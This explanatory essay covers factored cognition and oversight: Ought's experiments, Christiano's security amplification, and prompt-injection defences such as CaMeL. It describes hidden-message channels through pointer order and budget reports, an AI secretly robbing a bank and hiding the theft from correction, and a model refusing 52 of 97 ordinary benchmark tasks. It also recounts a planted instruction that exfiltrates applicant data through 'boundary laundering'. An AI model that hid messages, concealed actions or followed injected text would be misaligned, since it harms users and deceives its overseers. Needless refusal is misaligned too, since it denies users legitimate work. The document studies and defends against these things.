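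In a 2019 talk, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller gave an example in which the judge wants to know whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. One argument in its favour is that a television programme built a small boat from the same material. The judge can ask whether the presenters thought this would work at full size, and then choose between two quotes from the article. One shows that they doubted it, which answers the question. The judge makes progress on a historical question by reading only a few sentences.

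The method did not yet work reliably. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies they tried suited only this game. Skilled participants still made mistakes, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and let them vote. Trees also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed to explore only one branch and conceded the rest.

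### Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time

Ought (2020) simplified the task further in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotes from the review. A second expert picked quotes to rebut these steps. Judges saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown.

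Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges checked the smaller claims against quotes, while others checked whether the smaller claims supported the main one. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed a threshold.

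The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it chose settings that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%. It then looked for the highest recall (the share of true claims the method accepted).

| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
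| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2 the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. Ought chose the settings for this seemingly promising result after seeing the data. The chosen settings also gave perfect precision at depth 0, where judges had no evidence, because the method accepted only two claims and both were true. In another comparison of three settings, accuracy varied from 0.55 to 0.67. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the way Ought combined their estimates made a large difference.

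The results don't show that deeper arguments work better either. Some judges at depth 2 could read 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, although part of the extra text was standard wording. Also, Ought's employees wrote the arguments and knew what the experiment was for.

The errors are more informative about length limits. At a middling setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the critic was describing immature adults. The rebuttal quotes could total only 200 characters, which made this impression hard to correct. In some such cases about 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the relevant context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

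A pointer from each quote to the surrounding text would have let judges check some of these cases themselves. It would have helped less with another common error, in which judges didn't notice that necessary evidence was missing. Rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, so the second expert couldn't use them to say that the argument had skipped a step. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims as well.

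### What became of the work

By October 2019 Ought was building Mosaic2, a more flexible app for factored evaluation, debates and similar experiments. Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of that year and turned to Elicit, which at first helped people make forecasts and later became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

Ought also built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) for programs that make several calls to a language model. Ought described it as a debugger because it lets a programmer inspect the calls a program has made. A simple ICE program in Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* puts the full question into the model's prompt and gets back text without pointers.

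The idea of giving each node little to read continued in Elicit. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, gives the example of checking whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received the real treatment. The system might first ask which paragraphs mention placebos, then give one paragraph to a separate model call and ask only whether it says there was a placebo.

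## How much can one node learn when its messages are capped?

Mosaic limited the total number of characters that could enter a workspace. A message cap is a simpler rule that limits the length of each message but not the number of messages, so a node can still read any amount of text.

### Adding up what a node reads

A message of exactly L tokens carries at most L × log₂ V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary, but a cap of L tokens also allows shorter messages. Counting the empty one, the number of possible messages is

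1 + V + V² + ... + Vᴸ = (Vᴸ⁺¹ − 1) / (V − 1),

which is less than V/(V − 1) times Vᴸ. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the shorter messages add less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit, so we can ignore them.

A node's total intake is everything it reads while it exists. If its question has q tokens, its replies have r₁ to rₘ tokens and the pointers it expands have e₁ to eₙ tokens, the node can learn at most

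(q + r₁ + ... + rₘ + e₁ + ... + eₙ) × log₂ V bits.

Suppose V is 200,000, so each token carries up to 17.6 bits. A node reads a question of 50 tokens, expands two pointers and gets four replies.

| What the node reads | Tokens | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 50 | 880 |
| Two expansions of 200 tokens | 400 | 7,044 |
| Four replies of 100 tokens | 400 | 7,044 |
| Total intake | 850 | 14,968 |

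The bound still holds if the node chooses which pointers to expand as it goes along. Its first choice depends only on the question, and each later choice depends only on the question and what it has read so far, so the choices themselves add no information. Standing instructions add none either, because they are the same whatever the data.

A node needs far fewer than these 15,000 bits to locate any one token in a million-token document. Twenty yes-or-no replies, which carry 20 bits in total, are enough because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, though other nodes have to read the document to give those replies.

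### Without a limit on expansions

If each message is still capped at 200 tokens but the node can expand as many pointers as it likes, it can read a million-token document stored as a chain of 200-token pages. It opens the first page and follows each page's pointer to the next, reaching the end in 5,000 steps. The node takes in up to 17.6 million bits this way, more than a thousand times as much as before. Halving the cap would double the number of steps without reducing the total amount the node can read.

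Limiting expansions alone would not help if replies don't count toward the limit. A node that can't expand anything could still ask a helper to copy out the first 100 tokens of the document, then the next 100, and receive the whole text after 10,000 replies. The limit has to cover everything the node receives. Designers can cap the total, as in Mosaic, or cap both the size and the number of messages.

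A budget for the whole tree, such as the billion operations Christiano gave as an example for meta-execution, keeps the tree finite but doesn't separately limit how much each node can read. The first node could read the entire document itself and still have 999,995,000 operations left.

### Limits on memory

A node could also forget each page before it opens the next. Ought considers workspaces with registers, named slots whose contents a new result can overwrite. Suppose the question takes 50 tokens, one register holds the current page of 200 tokens, and another holds 100 tokens of notes. The node can go through all 5,000 pages without ever seeing more than 350 tokens at once. At the end it may know how often a name occurs, but it can't reproduce the document, because it keeps only its notes from earlier pages.

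The effects of different limits on a node with a 50-token question are as follows.

| Limits in force | Most it reads in its lifetime | Most it sees at once |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens per message | No limit | No limit |
| 200 tokens per message, 350 on screen | No limit | 350 tokens |
| 200 tokens per message, six messages after the question | 1,250 tokens | 1,250 tokens |
| All of these | 1,250 tokens | 350 tokens |

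A limit on the screen is enough to control how much the node can repeat later, but not to prevent damage from a single page. If page 37 contains an argument that changes the node's mind, the effect may survive in the notes long after the page is gone.

People, unlike fresh model calls, also remember things that are no longer on their screens. Ought suggests letting each worker take just one action in a workspace before someone else takes over.

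Revised answers can also get around a message cap. When people can keep improving a workspace after its first answer, as Ought planned, the system marks the parent workspace as stale whenever the answer changes, so that someone will look at it again. If a 100-token answer goes through 50 versions, the parent workspace receives up to 5,000 tokens, though it shows only 100 at a time. Ought was unsure how budgets should work here, but its best guess was to give each subquestion a small share at first and more later.

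### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

How low these limits should be depends on their purpose. The researcher William Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer (the person whose judgment amplification builds on).

A high-bandwidth overseer has a fixed time for each task, somewhere between 15 minutes and a day. They may read as much of the input as they can in that time, as well as the results of any work they delegate. The time limit still allows a lot of reading. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes.

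A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a finite set small enough for people to check in advance, and this limit covers replies as well as the question. The overseer can pass everything else on through pointers without reading it. Saunders at first pictured a high-bandwidth overseer in Christiano's approach, but came to believe that the version Christiano thought most likely to work needs a low-bandwidth one.

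Christiano hoped that a small enough set of queries would contain no attack, an input that makes a node stop cooperating. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ queries, quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. Picking out one of 10⁸ queries takes about 27 bits, and picking out one of 10³⁰ takes about 100.

The upper figure rests on intuition alone, but the lower one reflects how much testing people could do. One person who writes a new query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. Christiano guessed that people who look for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If they find them 50 times as often, ten people would find as many attacks in a year as 100 million random queries would.

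The node that takes in 850 tokens is far above this range, since it could receive about 10⁴⁵⁰⁶ different combinations of messages. With the same vocabulary, 27 bits is less than two tokens and 100 bits is less than six.

### How much text fits into 27 bits?

Saunders converted the two set sizes into more familiar units.

| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Set of 10⁸ | Set of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
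| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 4.7 | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | About 2.6 | 10 words | 38 words |

The first three rows come from simple counting. Six pixels can form 16⁶ pictures, or about 17 million, and seven can form more than 10⁸.

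The last row looks wrong, because 2.6 bits is very little for a word. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the entropy of English, the average number of bits that a word or letter needs under the most efficient code. From the frequencies of single words he got 11.82 bits per word, which he divided by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. At 2.62 bits per letter, the two sets hold 10.1 and 38.0 letters. These match Saunders's numbers of words almost exactly, so he seems to have used the figure for letters as if it applied to words. At 11.82 bits per word, the sets hold only about 2 and 8 words.

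Context makes text easier to predict, which lowers the figure. Shannon tested this by asking a person to guess passages one letter at a time. When the guesser knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. He concluded from such tests that long stretches of literary English carry about one bit per letter. At that rate, a word carries about 4.5 bits, and the two sets hold roughly 6 and 22 words.

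But an average is the wrong guide for a safety limit, because an attacker can choose untypical text. If a node accepts any ten words from the 8,727 in Shannon's calculation, it accepts more than 10³⁹ different messages. Most are nonsense, but they include every ten-word sentence that those words can form. To limit the set to 10⁸ messages, the system would have to check each message against a list of permitted ones or allow only messages of a fixed form.

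Copies of the same person could also fit more information into a message than its length suggests. Shannon showed this with a passage of 129 letters. A guesser got 89 of them right, and Shannon replaced those with dashes. The guesser's identical twin could restore the whole passage by making the same guesses. The twin would have to be identical in every respect, as the copies in HCH are but real twins are not. One Hugh could therefore learn much more than a stranger would from another Hugh's shortened or garbled message. This is another reason for designers to count each token at its full log₂ V bits.

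Christiano defined a query's complexity by its probability rather than by counting strings. He imagined picking queries at random by some sensible mixture of methods, and took −log of the probability of picking a given query as its complexity. A query that turns up once in 10⁸ picks has a complexity of about 27 bits, however long it is. No more than 10⁸ queries can be that likely, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. A common question such as "What is the capital of France?" may fall inside the limit, while a random string of ten letters falls outside. Christiano was sure this definition was not the right one and expected a better one to replace it.

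Ought's experiments gave participants far more than the 100 bits at which Christiano felt quite unsafe. A judge who read 650 characters of an album review took in roughly 650 bits, at a low estimate of one bit per character. The participants had little context, but they were still high-bandwidth overseers.

### Why a table could replace the overseer

If an overseer can only see 10⁸ different inputs, someone could show them every input beforehand and record their responses in a table. The system could then look up responses in the table instead of consulting the overseer. If the overseer's responses to the same input vary, the table can list several and the system can pick one at random. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

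A row of the table can contain subquestions to ask instead of a final answer. Saunders imagined a team of safety researchers who list 100 million queries and write down the subquestions to ask for each one, along with a little code to combine the replies. The six decisions that are enough to find the length of any list would be six rows of such a table.

At 30 seconds per input, one person would need about 830,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work, to fill in a table for 10⁸ inputs. A large organisation could do that. A table for 10³⁰ inputs would take one person about 10²⁴ years of nonstop work.

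In principle a table could replace a high-bandwidth overseer too, because only finitely many possible texts are short enough for a person to read in a day. But nobody could write that table or check it for mistakes, so in practice the argument matters only for small sets of possible texts.

The number of rows depends on everything the overseer can see when they act. If the question and each reply can be any of 10⁸ possible messages, a question and two replies can form 10²⁴ combinations, and a question and four replies can form 10⁴⁰, well beyond the size that worried Christiano. Keeping a question and two replies within 10⁸ combinations would limit each of the three to about 464 possible messages, which is less than 9 bits. Memory multiplies the rows in the same way, so if the overseer remembers the nine previous inputs as well as the current one, the table needs 10⁸⁰ rows.

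Saunders also described a version that keeps a person in the system. The researchers write a manual on how to divide questions, and a trained worker, Bob, follows it. Bob is in effect a compressed lookup table, much as a person can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, although nobody could list all the translations. Bob can also understand a misspelt question that the table might not include. But he has less chance to use such judgment when his inputs are very small, and the researchers could add misspelt questions to the table. Neither Bob nor the table can use skills that depend on seeing a whole text at once.

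### What the count leaves out

A limit that counts only ordinary words misses the information in the pointers themselves. If a sender can call a pointer anything from #1 to #1000, the choice of number carries almost 10 bits, and a name such as #forged-invoice would convey information in plain words. Ought's example avoids this because each node numbers its own pointers, so the first one is always #1.

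The order of pointers can also carry information. If pointers keep their names from node to node, a sender can arrange ten of them in 3,628,800 ways, enough to convey almost 22 bits. Numbering them afresh hides the order, but the reader can still see when the same pointer appears twice. A message with ten places for pointers allows 115,975 patterns of repetition, or almost 17 bits. That is very little for a node with an intake of 850 tokens, but well over half of what a low-bandwidth overseer may read.

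A node can also learn from which pointers it receives. Suppose a helper searches 20 contracts and returns pointers to those with a penalty clause. If the node recognises the pointers, the selection can carry up to 20 bits. If they are freshly numbered, the node learns only how many contracts have the clause, until it expands a pointer. Either way, the helper has decided what the node can read next. A helper who passes on only the three favourable reviews out of fifty can mislead the node without saying anything false or using any more of the node's intake.

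Budget reports can also carry information between nodes. In one budget scheme that Ought describes, a subcall reports how much of its budget it has used. If the budget is 1,000 steps, the report can take 1,001 values and so can carry almost 10 bits. A helper could send a hidden message by wasting steps to reach a chosen total.

For nodes that persist between questions, the limit needs to apply to the running total of what they have read. After 100 questions of 50 tokens each, the latest version of such a node has read 5,000 tokens of questions, plus any replies and expansions. If the limit reset with each question, an asker could deliver a long, misleading argument in instalments.

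The number of bits in a message doesn't indicate how much harm it can do. A page of random digits can hold thousands of bits and do nothing to the reader. A wrong "yes" to the question "Has the owner approved this payment?" is one bit and could cost a fortune. Short messages can also call up things the reader already knows, as "Who is John Galt?" does for anyone who has read *Atlas Shrugged*. Christiano's measure of complexity doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on how likely a query is to come up. Testers could use it to decide which queries to try first, but they would still have to find out what each one does to the reader.

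## Does limiting what each node reads make the whole system safer?

Christiano wanted nodes to read little because he thought this could make a group of people harder to attack than any one of its members. He called the problem of building such a group "security amplification". Having copies of a person vote doesn't solve it, because a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others too. Voting does help when a person misbehaves at random, say on one day in a million, since the other copies can outvote the one that goes wrong.

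A model that learns to imitate this person would have the same weakness. Designers could make the weakness worse by searching hard for outputs the person approves of, because such a search tends to find the cases where the person's judgment fails. Threats, trickery and faults in the software that displays the question could cause such failures.

### The argument, premise by premise

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single node, and let k⁰ be the complexity below which nodes stop dividing queries and simply answer them. Christiano's argument has five premises:

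1. Nodes have a procedure for dividing queries, such as meta-execution, in which they handle the input through pointers.
2. There is a suitable measure of a query's complexity.
3. Nodes can divide every query above k⁰ into strictly simpler ones.
4. Every query up to k⁰ is safe, so k⁰ is less than kᴬ.
5. A group behaves cooperatively if all of its members do.

Suppose k⁰ is 20 bits, kᴬ is 40 bits, and someone sends the group a 60-bit attack. Any node that read the whole input would fail, but no node reads all of it. The nodes divide it into pieces below 40 bits, and nothing that simple is an attack. Every node therefore cooperates, and so does the group.

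Taken literally, these premises rule out all attacks at once. Christiano expected less from a single round, because taking a thousand-word message apart word by word would require a great deal of work. In the first round, a group might handle single sentences by dividing them into words. A model then learns to imitate this group, and a second group, made of copies of the model, can handle the long message by dividing it into sentences.

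Each round was meant to multiply the attacker's work. If an attack takes one day of work at first, ten rounds that each double the work raise it to 1,024 days, while ten rounds that each add a day raise it to only 11. Either way, the process removes only weaknesses that come from the person. Training can introduce others, which need a separate solution.

### Why must a subquery drop about 5 bits?

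Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that his random process picks Q. Half of the time, this process picks a query and then picks one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. A subquery that many different questions lead to is therefore likely to be picked, so it counts as simple.

Suppose every query has N subqueries, and Q′ is a subquery of each of the queries Q₁ to Qₘ. The process arrives at Q′ in this way with probability

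½ × (µ(Q₁) + ... + µ(Qₘ)) × 1/N,

so µ(Q′) is at least the sum of the µ(Qᵢ) divided by 2N. If the m parent queries are all as likely as Q, then

k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) − log₂ m + log₂ 2N.

With 16 subqueries per query, log₂ 2N is log₂ 32, or 5. The formula therefore guarantees that Q′ is simpler than Q only if someone who sees only Q′ is missing more than 5 bits of information about the question it came from. If all the possible original questions are equally likely, there must be more than 32 of them.

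| Equally likely parents | Bits dropped | Greatest complexity of the subquery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 bits |
| 32 | 5 | 40 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 | 35 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 25 bits |

Pointers make it easier for a node to leave information out of a subquery. The subquery "When did #1 happen?" could come from asking whether #1 helped cause the Great Depression, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, or many other questions. If the node wrote out the event in place of #1, far fewer questions could have led to the subquery.

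Christiano didn't show that people can always divide queries this way. A node asked to check a long contract for traps might ask another to check all but the last page, which makes the second query almost as long as the first. He suspected a proper analysis would need a way of dividing questions in which any small set of subquestions leads back to a much larger set of questions.

### Are the simplest queries safe?

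People could test this premise directly by picking queries at random. A query with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 37% chance of being missed in 10⁸ picks, but only a 5% chance in 3 × 10⁸. A few hundred million random queries would therefore include most of the simple ones, though testers would still have to recognise the attacks among them.

A deliberate search for attacks would be faster than random queries. To match 10⁸ random queries, ten people would need five years at the low end of Christiano's guess about the speedup and less than three weeks at the high end. Matching 10³⁰ would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years even at the high end. But testers will mostly look for the kinds of attack they can imagine, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than the same number of random queries. If a search of 10⁸ queries found an attack on a careful overseer, Christiano expected that people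 could strengthen the overseer against it.

### A magic phrase

Suppose a node fails badly whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". If the system's designers don't know this, they can't filter the phrase out, and an attacker who does know only has to send it to one node.

In meta-execution, the phrase arrives behind a pointer, and different nodes work out its meaning through messages like these:

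| What a node reads | What is behind the pointers |
|---|---|
| The string with list of characters #1 | The letters |
| The sentence with list of words #1 | The words, each with a node that has read it and can answer questions about it |
| The assertion that #1 satisfies property #2 | A person, and something true of them |
| Does not satisfy the property #1 | The property that the person lacks |
| Is currently performing action #1 | The action of playing solitaire |

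Together, the nodes can establish that someone isn't playing solitaire, though no node has read the three words in a row.

Christiano also considered a harder version, in which a node fails if it even thinks of the phrase. A node that has seen "not playing so" might guess the rest. He proposed that nodes distrust their input and make some choices at random, so that an attacker can't control exactly what they write or think. For example, suppose an attack works only if a node chooses one particular wording of a message out of 20 equally good ones. If the node chooses at random, the attack works 5% of the time. If three separate trees process the input and the majority decides, it works about 0.7% of the time.

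Limiting what each node reads doesn't help if the phrase that makes a node fail is common. A node that fails at the words "one more" will come across them by accident. Christiano accepted that his method probably couldn't protect such a node, so the person the system starts with has to be fairly secure already.

### An unreasonably compelling argument

Suppose a very capable AI system writes a ten-page case for being put in charge of a hospital's power supply. The case is wrong, but it convinces everyone who reads it. Handling single words carefully won't help, because someone eventually has to decide whether the argument is good.

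A node could instead receive the question "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?", where #1 points to a conclusion and #2 and #3 point to premises. If it expands all three and trusts its first reaction, it gains little. To do better, it needs a procedure that relies less on such reactions. For example, it could ask other nodes what kind of claim #1 is and whether #2 would support any claim of that kind. Christiano believed that people could find procedures that were more accurate than a direct appeal to intuition and at least slightly more abstract, but he regarded this as something to test.

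He also suggested a way to tell when an argument has persuaded someone unreasonably. The evaluation went wrong if the person, after seeing a full description of how they were persuaded, would think they shouldn't have been. A node can apply this test to a record such as "I concluded that #1 followed from #2 and #3". If the record looks convincing but the conclusion is false, either one of the steps is faulty, and the nodes can break that step down in the same way, or the record itself is misleading.

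An attacker might construct an argument that convinces one node, and that node's record might then convince the node that reads it, and so on at every level. Further rounds of security amplification would not stop such an argument, so attacking the group could never be harder than finding one. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called unreasonable. He thought it much more likely that nodes wouldn't manage to evaluate arguments through pointers and would have to read them directly.

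Some judgments can't be divided because people react immediately and can't say why. An attacker could exploit an unreliable reaction, for instance with a disturbing thought experiment. The nodes could ask about many variants of the case, look for reasons to distrust this kind of reaction, and treat each reaction as only one piece of evidence.

Christiano spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, and became considerably more optimistic about these claims. However, he gave no measurements of how much harder the resulting groups were to attack. He later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note. According to Saunders, Christiano also thought that designers might be able to secure the final model by training it to improve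 its worst-case behaviour, even if the overseer remained insecure.

### Can safe nodes form an unsafe system?

When Christiano offered prizes for criticism of his approach, one critic started from the fact that nodes with pointers can together carry out any computation. A useful group of nodes might therefore treat some inputs as a program and run it. If an attacker wrote that program, the group could run it without any node failing, because each node would correctly perform one small step.

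Suppose a document contains a list of instructions: find the owner's bank details, put them in a letter, and address the letter to a certain company. One node reports the next instruction, another looks up the details, and a third fills in the address. Each node does the task it was given. The critic compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack on ordinary software in which the attacker adds no code but makes the program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order.

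One reply is that a system that can run any program in principle won't necessarily run whatever program it finds in its input. The critic granted this, but said that software often turns out to allow it by accident. Saunders added that designers might have to accept the possibility and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find. In that case, small inputs could make matters worse, because the group may be less able to notice an attack spread over many nodes. More generally, a node with a narrow view may not see what its work is for.

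Christiano said that a group can misbehave even if every member behaves well, and gave two ways this could happen. In one, an idea or habit spreads because it is good at getting nodes to pass it on, and eventually pursues its own goals. He thought that applying security amplification to whole groups, along with voting, would probably deal with this, but that people lacked the tools to analyse it.

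Harmless-looking questions can add up to a harmful plan. One node asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The description is bound to contain mistakes, and the best way to satisfy a mistaken description may be to stop the user from correcting it.

Christiano proposed changing the question to something like "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" A node that knows it is working from a guess has a reason to check with the user, and should reject any plan that depends on the user being unable to intervene. This seems sensible, but it requires every node that divides questions to understand the danger in advance. Christiano accepted that it would take more than people "being sensible", and hoped that further theoretical work would show which kinds of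 question to avoid.

### Does helpfulness survive when nodes divide the work?

Christiano calls a node "corrigible" if it is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and leaves the user in control. The researcher Wei Dai doubted that nodes with small inputs could behave this way. People often can't explain how they do things they do well, such as translating a sentence, and being helpful may be a similar skill.

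Wei Dai thought that to be corrigible, he would build a picture of the user from everything he knew, use it to interpret the request, and weigh the request against the user's values and control. A node that sees ten words can't do much of this. It may take an ambiguous request literally without noticing the ambiguity. Christiano proposed that the group could learn about people from outside sources, but Wei Dai thought the same dilemma would arise there, because large pieces of information might contain attacks and small pieces might leave out what the group needs to know.

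Much of the discussion that followed was about an example from Wei Dai. A user asks an AI system to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise that the user would object. Christiano attributed this mistake to a lack of ability. He would call the system incorrigible only if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped to start with nodes that don't deliberately evade correction, and expected larger groups of them to become better at understanding users and spotting ambiguities.

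Wei Dai then said he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, which weakens his original conclusion. But he still wanted to know how much nodes with small inputs could safely learn about helping people. This matters because a well-meaning system that knows too little about helping people could do something harmful, such as robbing a bank, and would not be much use even if it stopped when told to.

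Saunders replied that nodes wouldn't have to work everything out in a few minutes. Researchers could spend years deciding how a node should look for ambiguities and then train people to do it. Wei Dai asked why the researchers shouldn't just write a computer program instead. Christiano's main answer was that such a program might be far too slow to run, but amplification could train a fast model to imitate it. He also thought people can do more with small inputs than hand-written code can.

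The argument therefore depends on a method of reasoning in small steps that nobody has found. Christiano estimated that, if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance that people would explicitly understand such a method.

### Planners that never read the data

Security researchers have built and tested something similar to protect AI assistants from prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text, often hidden in an email or web page, to make a language model follow unwanted instructions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant called Marvin that can update its owner's to-do list from an email. If Marvin obeys whatever it reads, a stranger can email it instructions to delete all of the owner's messages.

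Willison's solution uses two models. The privileged model reads the owner's request and can use tools, for example to send email, but it never sees the contents of incoming messages. The quarantined model reads the messages but has no tools. Its answers are stored in variables, which serve as pointers that the privileged model can pass on but can't expand.

In 2025 Google DeepMind turned this pattern into a system called CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress". It works as follows:

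1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and stores the results in variables.
3. When the plan requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values involved against a set of security rules.

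The technology news site TechSpot gives `email = get_last_email()` as a typical line of such a program. The privileged model can write this line and use `email` later in the plan without seeing the message.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Sam a summary of some meeting notes. The plan might look like this, in simplified form:

```
notes = find_notes("Monday meeting")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", notes)
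address = ask_reader("What is Sam's address?", notes)
send_email(address, summary)
```

If someone has added "delete all files" to the notes, nothing happens, because the plan doesn't include that step and the quarantined model can't delete anything. But if they have added a false address for Sam, the plan runs as written and sends the summary to the attacker.

Willison's pattern doesn't prevent this by itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that combines CaMeL with formal logic to check plans before they run, explains how CaMeL prevents it. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. A rule can then forbid the assistant to email private notes to an address that isn't on the list of permitted readers. The interpreter can refuse the action or ask the owner to confirm it.

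CaMeL also addresses part of the objection that safe nodes might run an attacker's program, since the privileged model writes the program before any model reads the data. It doesn't test Christiano's claim that small inputs are safe, because it doesn't try to keep the quarantined model's inputs simple. That model may read a whole malicious web page and accept all of it as true, but CaMeL gives it no power to act.

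The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in settings such as banking and travel. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected system. A later paper, which Willison also reviewed, recommends six such designs, including CaMeL's. Its researchers thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

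### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL's designers designed it for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one protected agent gives work to others, as nodes in a tree do. They built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They also planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

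| Agent | What its privileged model reads | Effect of the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, which manages the others | The user's request | None |
| Database agent | "Retrieve the complete job applicant information" | None |
| Notification agent | "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary itself | Also emails the data to the outside address |

The orchestrator held the summary in a variable and never read it, but its plan pasted the variable's contents into the notification agent's instructions. The notification agent treats its instructions as trusted, so it followed the planted text. In HCH terms, one node put an unread pointer into a question, and the system expanded it before the next node saw the question. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

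They also prove that the problem is general. It affects any tree of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to use a tool and pass the result on. In any such tree, some request from an honest user will let the data change what the system does. An agent that has read the data through its tool may pass it down in an instruction to another agent, or return it to the agent above, which then includes it in its next instruction. A system can therefore be insecure even if all its parts are secure.

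Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends each instruction in two parts: a message that the receiving privileged model reads, and a set of variables that it can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any message whose wording depends on a tool's output. This stops agents from pasting in untrusted text by mistake, without relying on their judgment.

Untrusted data can still affect which branch of a plan runs. If a plan has the system ask one question when a tool returns "yes" and another when it returns "no", an attacker who controls the tool's output can choose which question gets asked. They can't add a third option, but they can still do harm if the plan contains a dangerous branch.

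Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on attacks by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents and running 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. The attacks succeeded at the following rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
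| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent left only about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all involving boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. The lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence for the defenses with GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since large tests with attackers who adapt their methods have broken every leading model. They also ran CaMeL without any security rules, so the results measure how well it protects the plan but not how well it would stop a false address.

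### What does the protection cost?

Agents complete fewer tasks when they plan without reading. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator gives professional tasks to four specialised agents. The figures below are the average drops in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points.

| Change | All five models | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
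|---|---|---|
| Adding CaMeL to each agent | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Moving from that to multi-CaMeL | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Total | 24.8 | 14.25 |

This loss is much larger than *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* would suggest. It reports near-equal performance for CaMeL, though on a different benchmark and with a single agent. Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. Keeping untrusted text out of messages between agents adds a small loss, which is too uncertain to establish for any single model. The two strongest models lost less than the average, so the loss may continue to fall as models improve.

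The losses on the divided version of AgentDojo followed a similar pattern but were harder to interpret, because Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognised the setting as a security test.

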